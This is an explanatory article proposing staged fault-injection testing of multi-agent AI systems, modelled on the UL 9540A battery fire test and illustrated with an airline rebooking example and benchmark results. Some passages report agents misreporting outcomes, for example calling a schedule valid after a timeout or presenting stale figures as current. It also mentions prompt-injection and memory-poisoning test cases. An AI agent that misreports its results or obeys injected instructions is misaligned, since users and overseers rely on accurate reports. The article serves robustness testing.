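# Staged fault-propagation testing of AI agents before deployment

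## How batteries are tested for spreading fires, and what a cascade is in an agent system

Staged fault-propagation testing is a proposed method for testing AI agents before release. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, choosing actions and using outside software. The tester plants one known error, checks whether the agent acts on it, and then repeats the test with more of the surrounding system attached, up to the other agents and the databases and services they share. The method borrows its structure from UL 9540A, a fire-safety procedure that laboratories have used since 2017 to test large batteries by forcing a cell to overheat and tracking the damage as it spreads.

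### The battery test, level by level

A lithium-ion cell that gets hot enough starts to heat itself. If it generates heat faster than it loses it, its temperature rises uncontrollably and it gives off gas that may burn or explode. Engineers call this thermal runaway. The heat can trigger thermal runaway in the next cell, and a single battery cabinet may hold several hundred cells.

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing and standards organisation now known as UL, published the first edition of UL 9540A in November 2017. It covers stationary batteries, which store electricity for buildings and power grids. According to *Large-Scale Fire Testing of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), a fact sheet from the trade association American Clean Power, testing under the first five editions (2017 to 2025) went through four levels in order: cell, module, unit and installation. A module is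 a group of connected cells, a unit is a rack or cabinet of modules with its controls, and the installation is the room or container where units stand side by side.

Figures for a commercial system made by the Chinese manufacturer CATL illustrate the sequence. UL (2021) reported on the cell, and UL (2022) reported on the module and the complete cabinet, which holds eight modules of 52 cells each. Both reports follow the fourth edition.

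At the cell level, technicians stuck film heaters to a fully charged cell and raised its surface temperature by about 4 °C a minute until it went into thermal runaway. This test is partly meant to find a dependable way to make the cell fail, which every later test needs. If a film heater does not work, the tester may overcharge the cell or damage it mechanically. Four CATL cells released gas at an average of 168 °C and went into runaway at an average of 240 °C, with a range of 224 to 262 °C. A fifth, heated inside a sealed vessel, gave off 221 litres of gas, over a third of it hydrogen. Testing could have ended there only if both the tester could not drive the cell into runaway and the cell's gas would not burn in any mixture with air. UL found that neither was true, so the module test followed.

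The module test determines how many cells the tester must force into failure before the failure spreads by itself. The tester heats one cell and, if the runaway does not spread to its neighbours, heats more. *An inside look at the updates to UL 9540A* (2025), UL Solutions' guide to the fifth edition, defines spread as runaway in at least one cell that the tester did not set off, caused only by the energy of the failed cells. As an example of a sufficient number of cells to force into failure, the guide gives three for cells above 10 ampere-hours and, for smaller cells, as many as add up to 30 ampere-hours. In the CATL module, which had 280 ampere-hour cells, one was enough, and its runaway spread to two adjacent cells without flame. Instruments recorded the heat, smoke and gas that the module released, and observers looked for flame or debris outside the casing.

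The test keeps adding faults until something goes wrong because its later levels are meant to check the barriers between modules and between cabinets. A fault that stops in the first cell never reaches those barriers.

Engineers have argued over how realistic the procedure is. According to IEEE Electrification (2021), one side points out that the most likely cause of a real fire is a short circuit inside a single cell, and that several neighbouring cells would hardly ever short at once. The other side replies that an electrical arc could heat several cells together. This dispute matters less to the design of the test than it might, because testers heat three cells to learn whether the next barrier holds when they fail, not to estimate how often three cells fail together.

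Under the fifth edition, testing can stop at the module level if the cell's gas is not flammable, no flame leaves the module, and the module's outer surface stays below the temperature at which the cells vent. The CATL cell's gas was flammable, so the cabinet went on to the unit test.

Here the tester places a complete unit beside instrumented walls and "target" units, which are usually empty shells fitted with sensors, at the spacing the manufacturer intends for real sites. The tester then makes one module inside the complete unit fail. According to Intertek's *Test Report ANSI/CAN/UL 9540A:2019* (2025), which goes through the fourth edition clause by clause, the heaters must match those of the module test in type, number and position, so that the same fault starts both tests, and the failing module must sit where it exposes its neighbours to the most heat. The tester may not rely on the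 battery's own electronic controls to stop the fire. In the CATL test, the cooling pipes were empty and the built-in extinguisher had no power, both at the manufacturer's request, which left the cabinet's physical construction to contain the fire.

The heated cell vented after 39 minutes and went into thermal runaway after 42. One neighbouring cell followed 90 seconds later, and the runaway spread no further. The voltage of the module containing the two cells fell by 18 volts, while no other module lost more than a tenth of a volt. The target cabinets reached at most 30 °C in a room that was already at 29 °C.

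UL compared these readings with fixed limits. For an indoor cabinet of this kind, no flame may appear outside the unit, and the modules in the target units must stay below the venting temperature from the cell test, here 168 °C. Combustible walls may not become more than 97 °C hotter than the surrounding air. No explosion or build-up of explosive gas may occur, and the heat reaching the escape route may not exceed 1.3 kilowatts per square metre. The cabinet met every limit, so the installation test was unnecessary.

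These limits allow a good deal of damage inside the unit. Intertek heated one cell in a module of twelve. Three more went into thermal runaway and another seven vented, leaving one intact, but no other module caught fire and the unit met its criteria. TÜV Rheinland (2024), a German testing company, heated three cells at once in a different product and afterwards found two more damaged, again with no spread to other modules. Containment here means that the damage stopped at a boundary the tester had named in advance, so it is a poor measure of how much burned inside that boundary. A single run also doesn't show how far a fault usually travels. In the CATL system, the fault spread from the same heated cell to two neighbours in the module test and to one in the unit test.

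If a unit exceeds the limits, the tester repeats the unit test inside a room with the intended fire protection in place, along with any overhead cables that could carry flame. This test evaluates the fire protection, which the designers revise if it fails. According to Schraiber and Schwalb's *Understanding UL 9540A, NFPA 855 and Large-Scale Fire Testing*, most manufacturers did not need this test because they designed their products to meet the unit-level criteria.

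UL did run the installation test on mock-ups. Barowy, Klieger and colleagues (2021), in *UL 9540A Installation Level Tests with Outdoor Lithium-ion Energy Storage System Mockups*, placed a battery unit and two partly filled neighbours in a shipping container and made one cell fail, three times over with different protection:

- With no fire suppression, runaway passed through every module of the first unit and of one neighbour within three hours.
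- An extinguishing gas, released a minute after the first cell failed, did not prevent the same spread. Battery gas that had collected in the container exploded 44 minutes after that first failure, when only one module had been in runaway.
- A water spray kept the surroundings cooler, and only one module in the neighbouring units ran away, after the water was off. The container still had its explosion, with the spray running.

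A cell or module test could hardly have exposed the problem with the extinguishing gas, because the problem arose from the container, where battery gas could collect, and from a protective system that is part of the installation.

### Stopping early, and what the report is for

Under these editions, the tester could skip the remaining levels if the product met the criteria at the current one. This saved an expensive test, but it relied on the assumption that a fault contained at one level would do no harm at the next. The 2026 revision of the standard largely dropped that assumption.

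The tester could also stop a single run. Under the fourth edition, according to Intertek, a unit test ends when every module in the failing unit has cooled to room temperature, when the fire reaches the neighbouring units or the walls, or when conditions endanger the staff or the building. The fifth edition added conditions for ending the test when a battery is plainly cooling, such as a module temperature below 60 °C. A run that ends because the fire has escaped the unit is as complete as one that ends in cooling, since both show whether the fire spreads at that level. The report must distinguish the two outcomes, so the fifth edition requires it to give the circumstances in which the test ended.

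UL 9540A is a test method, and its criteria determine which test comes next. Products are certified under a separate standard, UL 9540. UL states on the first page of the CATL report that issuing it "in no way implies Listing, Classification or Recognition by UL", and adds that it neither chose the sample nor checked that the sample matched the cabinets the factory sells. TÜV Rheinland likewise describes its report as test data only, with no right to a test mark. The people who must design and approve a site can use the data to decide how far apart to place cabinets or how to ventilate a room. *UL 9540A Large Scale Testing of Energy Storage Systems* (Barowy, 2019) names fire protection consultants, insurers, building owners and fire departments among the users of the data. Manufacturers also like to publicise their results as a sign of safety, according to the trade publication Energy-Storage.news,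 although the method had no pass or fail at the time of its 2025 article.

### Agents, faults and cascades

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to outside software, such as to read a customer's record or move a reservation. The agent's language model uses the software's reply to choose the next step. The agent often has no other information about what happened, so if the reply is wrong, everything it does afterwards may be based on that error.

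Larger jobs involve several agents. One agent may hand part of its task to another, called a subagent, which returns a result. Agents also affect one another without exchanging messages, through shared state, which is data that more than one of them can read or change, such as a calendar, a customer database or a file of notes. An error in shared state can remain there until an agent reads it, perhaps long after the agent that wrote it has finished.

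Suppose a traveller asks a travel-planning system to move a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday. A booking agent calls the airline's change tool, which reports success even though the passenger is still booked on Tuesday's flight. The booking agent enters Wednesday in the shared itinerary. A hotel agent reads the itinerary and cancels the room for Tuesday night, and another agent writes to a client to postpone a meeting on Wednesday morning. No error message has appeared, and both of these agents have done what a competent assistant would do with the same information, but the traveller will arrive at the airport a day after the flight left.

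The fault in this example is the tool's false reply. If a tester had written that reply on purpose, at a chosen point in the run, it would be a planted fault. Engineers call this practice fault injection. Adoption means that an agent treats the error as true in something it says or does, as the booking agent did when it entered Wednesday in the itinerary. A cascade occurs when a fault in one part causes further faults in parts that had been working. Here, the cancelled room and the postponed meeting are separate errors, and correcting the flight would not undo them.

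A test that recorded only whether the trip came out right would not distinguish the fault, its adoption and the cascade. If the booking agent had looked up the reservation after the change, it would have found Tuesday still there and could have tried again, so there would have been a fault without adoption. If it had told the traveller that the flight had moved but written nothing that another agent could read, there would have been adoption but no cascade among the agents. A developer can deal with adoption by making the booking agent check its own changes, but the hotel agent would still cancel rooms in response to any entry in the itinerary, even a wrong one from another source.

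In a cascade, one fault must also cause another. If the hotel agent cancels a room because it misread the traveller's name, the system has two separate faults rather than a cascade, however bad the combined result. Battery testers likewise count a cell as part of the spread only if the failure of other cells was the sole cause of its own. The cause is easier to establish in a battery because a thermocouple on the neighbouring cell shows the heat arriving.

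The proposed test for agents would borrow three features of the battery method. The tester would plant a known fault at a known point. The test would then move up through levels, from a single tool call (the counterpart of the cell) to one agent, to a workflow of several agents, and to the installation, meaning the agents and the systems they are connected to. At each level the tester would measure how far the fault had spread, against a boundary set beforehand. The module test's way of choosing the size of the fault may also be worth borrowing. If an agent catches the planted error at once, the tester could plant a more convincing one so that the safeguards further along are tested too. No standards body appears to have issued a test for agents modeled on UL 9540A, and the case for one has to rest on fault-injection studies that researchers designed for other purposes.

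## Dividing the system into levels and choosing the fault

As in the battery test, the tester must define the levels before the first run. A battery is already physically divided into cells, modules and cabinets. An agent system has no such physical boundaries, so the tester must decide where one level ends and the next begins.

### The four levels

The call level covers a single tool request, the reply, and the agent's first use of that reply. The agent level adds the rest of the agent's run, including its other tools and its memory. The workflow level covers several agents working on one task. The installation level adds whatever the workflow interacts with, usually outside systems, agents in other workflows, and people.

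A boundary between levels belongs wherever information or a change of state can pass to something that may act on it. A note that an agent writes for itself stays inside the agent level. But if a second agent can search the folder containing the note, writing it crosses into the workflow level, even if neither agent has messaged the other.

Such links are easy to overlook in the code. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads the source code of an agent system and draws a graph of its parts, including agents, prompts, tools, memories and control policies (for example, a rule that a person must approve every email). In the graph, component links show what each agent consists of, control-flow links show which agent can start which tool or other agent, and data-flow links show where information can travel. In the paper's example, a research agent can hand work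 to an operations agent that sends email, and the two share a stored conversation. An analysis of ordinary function calls would miss both connections, because the agent framework creates them from settings.

The graph contains every link that the program permits, because nobody can tell from the code which ones a language model will use in a given run. When drawing boundaries, it is better to include too many links than too few, since an unused link adds only a little work for the tester, while a missing one lets a fault escape unobserved. The graph covers only the agent program, so if an accounting system copies the agents' database every night, the tester will probably have to learn that from the accounting staff.

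Testers can instead divide the system by permissions, grouping its parts by what they may do or by who may stop them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, takes a version of this approach. It sorts deployments into three tiers according to whether one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. The tiers matter because a company can shut down its own agent but needs a partner's help to correct the partner's records. Permissions are also easy to list before a run, and they show which agents could do the most damage.

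A fault can spread between agents even when each stays within its permissions. Suppose one agent may only edit bookings and another may issue refunds. If the first writes a wrong fare into a record and the second refunds that amount, the error has passed from one permission group to the other. A test of spread should therefore define its levels by the flow of information rather than by permissions. The tester can then note the permissions at each boundary, because they determine who could have stopped the fault there and who would have to repair the result.

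### An airline rebooking system

An airline might use agents to rebook passengers after a cancelled flight. A coordinating agent reads the passenger's request and divides the work among three subagents. The reservations agent finds a seat and changes the booking, the payments agent charges or refunds the difference in fare, and the messages agent writes to the passenger.

All four agents share a database with one record per case. Each record holds the old flight, the new flight, the fare difference and the status. Two outside systems take data from the database. The airline's finance system copies the payments into its accounts each night, and a loyalty programme run by a partner company awards points for the new flight.

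| Connection | What passes | Level where it enters the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reservations agent and booking tool | Free seats, confirmation of a change | Call |
| Payments agent and its fare and payment tools | Amounts, confirmation of a payment | Call |
| Messages agent and email tool | Text, delivery status | Call |
| Each agent and its own notes | Findings from earlier steps | Agent |
| Coordinating agent and subagents | Instructions and results | Workflow |
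| Agents and shared database | Flights, fare difference, status | Workflow |
| Agents and shared memory | Lessons from earlier cases | Workflow |
| Agents that use the same login | Access, and the loss of it | Workflow |
| Coordinating agent and any agent it creates | Task, history, settings, login | Workflow |
| Database and finance system | Payments | Installation |
| Database and loyalty programme | Flight and fare | Installation |
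| Messages agent and passenger | New itinerary, the passenger's answer | Installation |
| Payments agent and airline staff | Refunds above £100, for approval | Installation |

A single database entry can cross two boundaries at once because the messages agent and the finance system both read it. The tester therefore has to watch both of them, as well as the component that wrote the entry.

Shared memory is separate from the database and easier to overlook. After a false reply, the reservations agent might store a note that a certain evening flight takes standby passengers, and an agent might read that note in the next day's run for a different passenger. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that takes the same route, in which text planted in one agent's private memory enters the shared memory and influences an agent that never saw the source. Watching the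 messages between agents would not reveal this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, warns that corrupt data can spread through shared memory faster than checks on single agents can contain it, because each agent trusts the store. The tester also has to reset this memory between runs, or a planted fault will carry over into the next clean run.

A failure can spread between agents that share credentials even if they exchange no information. If the reservations agent retries a failing request so often that the database locks its account, the payments agent stops too if it uses the same account. Both agents' entries also appear under the same user name, so the tester may be unable to tell which agent wrote a wrong fare.

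The coordinating agent might also create an extra agent during the run, perhaps to deal with a family of six. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes how such a subagent can inherit its parent's memory, tool settings and login profiles. The new agent would then automatically receive any error in the coordinating agent's history, and it would be missing from a list of agents made before the run. The tester can switch off this ability in the first tests, or have the system record each new agent and what it inherited. All four agents may also run on the same language model and so make the same mistake without any connection between them.

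### Recording what crosses each boundary

To follow a fault across these connections, the tester needs a record of the run that marks each boundary. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this, llmmas-otel, which builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what distributed software does. The record of one run is called a trace. It consists of spans, each describing one operation.

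The outermost span is the session, which for the airline would be one passenger's request. It contains spans for the phases of the work, and those contain spans for each agent's steps. Further spans record each message between agents, each tool call and each call to a language model. A message span records the sender, the receiver, the channel, a preview of the text and a digital fingerprint that changes if the text does. If the reservations agent reports the same result in two runs but the coordinating agent passes on different instructions, comparing the fingerprints will show where the runs diverged.

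The same tool injects faults at the points where it records. It can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool call time out or return a malformed reply, and do much the same to a language model call. The affected operation keeps its usual type of span, with added fields that name the fault and the rule that triggered it, so the developer can compare a faulty trace with a clean one step by step. The developer marks the boundaries in the existing program only once and can then run different faults.

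Seyedghorban and colleagues tried this with a harmless fault, a one-second pause, on 30 programming tasks with five runs per condition. In a small system of two agents, pausing a message between them added an average of 1.3 seconds of running time per second of pause. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents design, write and test software, the average was 59 seconds and the median was 6.6.

They read the ChatDev figure as a cascade, but such a wide gap between the mean and the median indicates that a few runs account for most of the delay. A pause gives a model no new text to react to, and agents' runs differ in length anyway, so some of those 59 seconds may be ordinary variation. Comparing two sets of clean runs would show how much run length normally varies.

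The tool has gaps that matter for the airline. It does not yet plant faults in memory, and its list of tool faults does not include returning a plausible but wrong value, although users can add fault types. Users also have to compare traces themselves. The trace will end at the database unless the airline adds its own recording to the finance system.

### Loud and silent faults

The most important choice is whether the fault is loud or silent. A loud fault is visible in the reply, as a timeout, an error code or a malformed answer. A silent fault is correctly formatted and has no error attached. It may be a plausible wrong value, such as a refund of £84 where £48 is due, or a false report of success, such as a confirmation for a booking that never changed.

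The test bench in *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compares the two. It runs an agent once with working tools and stores all their replies. It then reruns the task from the stored replies with exactly one changed, and calls the real tools only when the agent departs from its earlier path. Mazumder and Lia wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each of twelve fault types and tried them on five combinations of language model and controlling software.

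| Fault type | What the agent must do to pass | Mean passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Acknowledge it, invent nothing | 8.6 |
| Tool error | Report it, invent nothing | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | Report it, seek no way round | 8.8 |
| Renamed or missing field | Detect the mismatch | 10.0 |
| Out-of-date value | Say that the value may be old | 5.0 |
| Two tools disagree | Acknowledge the conflict | 5.2 |
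| Answer to a different question | Notice that it does not fit | 4.6 |
| Empty result without an error | Treat it as missing data | 4.2 |
| Hidden instruction in the reply | Ignore it | 10.0 |
| Hidden instruction in the tool's description | Ignore it | 9.2 |
| Invented fact | Refrain from repeating it | 9.8 |
| Instruction to send user data elsewhere | Refrain from sending it | 7.8 |

The agents handled tool errors about twice as well as wrong data. In one scenario the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, with the year attached. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current. The weakest agent handled only three of ten timeouts. With automatic retries it handled all ten, but it still handled only three or four of ten out-of-date values, whichever fix the developers tried. Mazumder and Lia wrote the wrong-data scenarios themselves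 and took most of the tool-error ones from an earlier benchmark, so the two groups may differ in difficulty for reasons other than the type of fault.

Other experiments found similar results. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models and recorded whether the agent treated the tool's reply as a problem. Agents did so after 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detect silent faults. Detection rates for the three loud faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) were within one percentage point of each other, although these faults require quite different remedies. The agents seem to have reacted to the presence of an error message and paid much less attention to the content of the data.

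Stronger models have the same weakness. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took nine e-commerce workflows from commercial use, stopped each recorded run at a chosen point, and gave the agent a correct result, a silently wrong one or an open failure before letting it continue. Across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, success rates were 72–83% after a correct result, 51–56% after an open failure and 28–40% after a silent error. The history before that point was identical in all three versions, so the differences come from the result itself.

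Silent faults are a better starting point for testing how faults spread, because a loud fault is more likely to stop at the first call. A loud fault returns an error message, which contains no value for the agent to use in its next call. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, agents reused the wrong value in 42.2% of the follow-ups to silent failures but never reused the content of an error message.

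The set should still include loud faults, because an agent can turn one into a silent fault. In an AgentCheck run, a tool that checks scheduled jobs timed out without returning a result, and the agent reported that the schedule was valid. Anything downstream would have received a confident false statement with no sign of the timeout.

Faults can also start outside the tools. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) published AgentChaosBench, a collection of 275 traces from five applications with three to five agents each. They ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten fault types. In some fault types, a tool call fails, is delayed, repeats endlessly, returns a corrupted reply or goes to the wrong tool. Others delay or misdirect work between agents, flood a model with text, or make a safety check approve a request it should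 block.

They then removed all marks of the fault and asked five language models to name it from the trace. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named it correctly on its first guess in 24.8% of the faulty cases, compared with about 9% by chance. When the fault was an openly failing tool, every model included it in its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases. No model did so in more than 5 of 25 cases for a corrupted reply, or more than 1 of 25 for a bypassed safety check.

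Adding the clean trace for comparison helped the models identify oversized text and slow tools, but made corrupted replies slightly harder to identify. Four of the five models were small, so current models might do better. Even so, a tester should keep a separate record of which fault they planted and where, rather than expect to reconstruct it from the trace.

### How long, how strong and where

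A one-off fault affects a single call, while a persistent one returns whenever the agent repeats the request. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds, in loud and silent forms, in a benchmark called ToolMaze. They counted a recovery if the agent retried successfully, found another route or sensibly gave up. With a warning in the prompt that tools might fail, agents recovered from about 81% of one-off loud faults and 38% of persistent loud ones. For silent faults, the figures were about 28% and 18%.

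Whether a fault persists determines which defence the test exercises. In RITE, a repeated call never returned the planted value, so an agent could recover by calling the tool again. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, made their faulty service return the same wrong number every time, so an agent that repeated the call saw the error confirmed. Only a different source or a different kind of query helps against such a fault. A tester who plants only one-off faults might conclude that always asking twice is a sufficient safeguard.

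In the battery test, setting more cells on fire makes the fault stronger, but for an agent, a larger error is often a weaker test. A refund of £4,800 on a £200 ticket looks absurd, and at this airline it would go to staff for approval anyway. A strong silent fault needs a value that is believable but wrong enough to change what happens next, and making the value more wrong tends to make it less believable.

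Zhang and colleagues judged that 21 of the 167 errors planted in RITE would have left the business result unchanged. In one case, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds both passed a 60-second threshold. A test using that error would have shown the system working normally whether or not the agent had noticed the error.

The kind of error matters as much as the amount. Agents in RITE kept only 18% of their normal success rate when the planted value was a category at the wrong level of detail, and 61% when it was a similar but incorrect product or person. They noticed wrong numbers most often, but these still cut success to 30% of normal. Wrong categories may do more damage because an agent can spot them only by considering the rest of the case. For the airline, a wrong fare class ("flexible" for "standard") might therefore propagate further than a wrong amount.

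The last choice is when to plant the fault during the run. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of what fault-injection tests can prove, observes that this timing determines what the agent can learn afterwards. Later calls may reveal trustworthy information that contradicts the error before the agent acts, only after it acts, or never. Two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way even though one agent ignored a contradiction and the other was never shown one. If the payments agent receives the wrong refund before it opens the ticket record, it can catch the mistake when it reads the record. If it has already read the record and will not do so again, it must remember the correct fare to catch the mistake.

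An error's position within the task also has an effect. In RITE, agents noticed early errors more often than late ones but completed fewer of the tasks with early errors, possibly because more steps still depended on the affected value. Only 13 of the 167 planted errors came late, so the evidence is weak.

The tester must also choose whether to give the fault to one agent or several. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the same error either to one agent or to every agent that received the shared input, and compared each agent's input and output with those of a clean run. The tester can see whether an error spreads by putting it in a single reply to the payments agent. A fault in the shared record reaches several agents at the start, so finding it in all of them later is weak evidence that it passed from one to another.

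A full description of one fault for the airline could read as follows. The fare tool answers the first request for the fare difference, and every repeat of it, with a refund of £84 instead of £48, in the normal format and with a success code. Only the payments agent calls this tool. The correct fare remains in the ticket record, which the agent can open before it pays, and the £84 refund is below the £100 limit for staff approval.

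### Checks before the first test

Before testers inject a fault, the system should be able to complete the task repeatedly. In Kraishan's trials, two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate was 84.4% for the most consistent model and 41.7% for the three least consistent. With a silently corrupted value, 60.4% of runs matched a clean run, which is within that ordinary variation. A tester who compared each faulty run with one clean run and expected a perfect match would have blamed the fault for mismatches in nearly 40% of the runs.

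The tester can keep only tasks that the system completes every time, though these tend to be the easy ones, or accept variable tasks, which means running each condition many times. Replaying stored replies, as AgentCheck does, removes the variation that comes from the tools. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios this way, with the models on their least random setting, each scenario got the same verdict every time.

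The second check is whether the fault took effect, since an agent may never make the call that carries it. In Kraishan's trials, timeouts fired in 99% of runs and corrupted values in 97%, but renamed parameters fired in only 74% and missing tools in 71%. He excluded the runs in which no fault fired, since counting them would have made the agents look more robust than they were. But this selects for runs in which the agent's own choices led it to the fault. ToolMaze avoids some of this selection by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that whichever one the agent picks first will fail.

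Kraishan also tested the fault-planting software before collecting any data. On every task, he confirmed that clean runs contained no planted fault, that each fault fired exactly once and no earlier than intended, and that a corrupted value kept its type and did not change the underlying records. For AgentChaosBench, Zhang and colleagues compared each faulty trace with its clean counterpart to look for the fault's expected sign, such as three identical calls for an endless loop. Where the sign was missing, they repaired the mechanism and kept the case, because dropping it would have favoured faults that are easy to see.

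Even this check did not work for one fault, a 15-second delay in a message between agents. The delay changed the measured time by anywhere from -3 to +26 seconds because the receiving agent's own working time varied so much.

Finally, the fault should look like something the real tool could return. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that whether an agent admits a failure or invents an answer depends on the exact content of the fault. Simulated files and stock error messages do not reproduce the content of a real fault, such as a refusal from the operating system or a locked database. The airline would do better to lock a copy of its real database than to write "database locked" into a reply.

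Silent faults are common. Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research services. Eleven services returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one mistake, and one count was 691 times too large. The experiment also suggests a more natural way to plant a fault. For nine of these services, the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation that the agent read and left the service alone. The service then produced the wrong number itself, and unprotected agents gave a wrong answer in 89.8% of runs.

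A realistic fault need not be frequent, as with the three heated cells of the battery test. The airline may plant an error that its fare tool has made only once. It can look for candidate faults in its own incident records, especially at the connections between components. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analysed 22 silent failures in a single personal-assistant system and found that the longest-lasting ones, up to 60 days, occurred at these connections, where no test ran.

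## Measuring whether a planted fault spread

Suppose the airline plants its false £84 refund in 200 cases, and the agents get 70 of them wrong. The airline cannot conclude from this that the fault spread, because the agents may have failed some of those cases anyway. In the main experiment described below, agents got 52.4% of their tasks wrong with no planted fault.

### Running every task twice

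The tester can separate the fault's effect from ordinary failure by running each task twice with the same model and software, once with the fault and once without. Here is an invented example with 200 such pairs:

| | Right with the fault | Wrong with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the fault | 124 | 30 |
| Wrong without the fault | 6 | 40 |

The agents fail 46 of the 200 clean runs (23%) and 70 of the 200 runs with the planted fault (35%). The risk difference is the failure rate with the fault minus the rate without it, here 12 percentage points. It can also be calculated from the 36 pairs in which the two runs ended differently, since the other 164 cancel out. Only the faulty run failed in 30 of those pairs and only the clean run failed in 6, so the difference is (30 − 6) / 200 = 0.12.

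A wrong refund amount is unlikely to help an agent, so the six pairs that went wrong only without the fault probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. Similar variation must also account for some of the 30, and subtracting six roughly corrects for it.

The tester also needs to know how precise the 12 points are. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the variance for a similar problem, comparing a compressed language model with the original on the same questions. With b = 30, c = 6 and N = 200, their formula gives a standard error of

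√(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N = √(36 − 2.88) / 200 ≈ 0.029.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 6 to 18 points. If the tester had ignored the pairing and treated the two failure rates as coming from separate sets of tasks, the interval would have been about 3 to 21 points.

The exact McNemar test checks whether chance alone could explain the difference. If the fault had no effect, a pair whose two runs disagree would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value, about 0.00007, is the probability that 36 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 6, in either direction.

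The exact McNemar test tends to miss real effects when there are few pairs. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its behaviour in 9,595 scenarios. With the false-alarm rate set at a nominal 5%, the actual rate was below 4% in all of them and usually below 3%. In a fault test, a method this conservative can overlook real spread. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In one of their examples, eight of 21 children changed after a transplant, seven for the worse and one for the better. The exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p version 0.039.

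A paired test shows that the fault changed the results, but not whether the agent could have caught it. That depends on timing, which *SSCBench* examines.

### One wrong argument, 1,085 pairs

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) used this design with seven models and simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After the model wrote its first tool call, the test software planted a fault by replacing one argument (a value sent with the call) with another valid one. For example, it changed London to Manchester in a weather request, or moved a date by 180 days. The agent then received a correct reply to the altered request. The software left later calls alone, so the agent could still recover by noticing the mismatch and calling the tool again.

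The fault raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, a risk difference of 22.0 percentage points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). Only the faulty run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the clean run was wrong in 47. The agents got 516 tasks right without the fault, and they got 55% of those wrong with it.

In many runs the fault could not act because the agent made no valid call. Gurram therefore separately analyzed the 376 pairs in which the faulty run made at least one call and none of its calls failed. In these pairs, the error rate rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This result is more useful to a tester who wants to know what a fault does once it reaches its target, but it is weaker evidence that the fault caused the errors, because the pairs were selected by what happened after the fault. For example, a pair would be excluded if the agent reacted to the strange reply with a malformed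 second call.

Five models' failure rates rose by 25 to 36 points with the fault. GPT-4o-mini's rose by only 2.9 points and Gemini-2.0-Flash's by 0.6, but Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 faulty runs and failed about 95% of tasks with or without the fault, and GPT-4o-mini often sent calls that the tools rejected. Ranking the models by risk difference alone would make these two look the most robust, so the tester should also report the failure rate without the fault and the number of runs that the fault reached.

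A wrong outcome does not always mean that the fault spread. In 157 of the 286 pairs, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 135 of these, its answer also contained values that the correct reply did not support, which counts as adoption. In another 39 pairs, the agent refused to answer, so the task failed but the false value went no further. The tester should count such refusals separately from adoption.

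Searching the output for the planted value misses some cases where the agent adopted it. For example, if the fault replaces London with Manchester in a call, the agent can report Manchester's temperature as London's without mentioning Manchester. When the corrupted call ran without an error, the substituted value appeared in only 22.1% of the answers.

### Why the model judges missed the effect

The figures so far come from a validator, a program that applies fixed rules and involves no language model. Gurram also scored the same 1,085 pairs in three other ways:

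| Scoring method | Wrong without the fault | Wrong with the fault | Difference, all pairs (points) | Difference where calls ran cleanly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Majority of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini as the only judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Matching words with a reference text | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 | −9.6 |

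The 95% interval for the three judges together ran from −0.2 to 5.6 points, which includes zero, so a tester who relied on them could have concluded that the fault had no effect.

The validator passes a run only if it meets four conditions. The agent must have called the required tools, and the calls that ran must have had the right arguments. Changes to stored data must be exactly those the task required. The answer must contain every required value, and its values must agree with what the correct call returns. The validator can compute that correct result because most simulated tools always give the same output for the same input. When Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls, every reply matched the original. The validator takes the right arguments from the user's request because the benchmark's answer key contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks.

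The condition on arguments makes the validator strict, because a faulty run fails unless the agent repeats the corrupted call correctly, even if its answer is right. In 22 of the 157 pairs mentioned above, failing to repeat the call correctly may have been the agent's only error. Without those 22, the effect would still be about 20 points.

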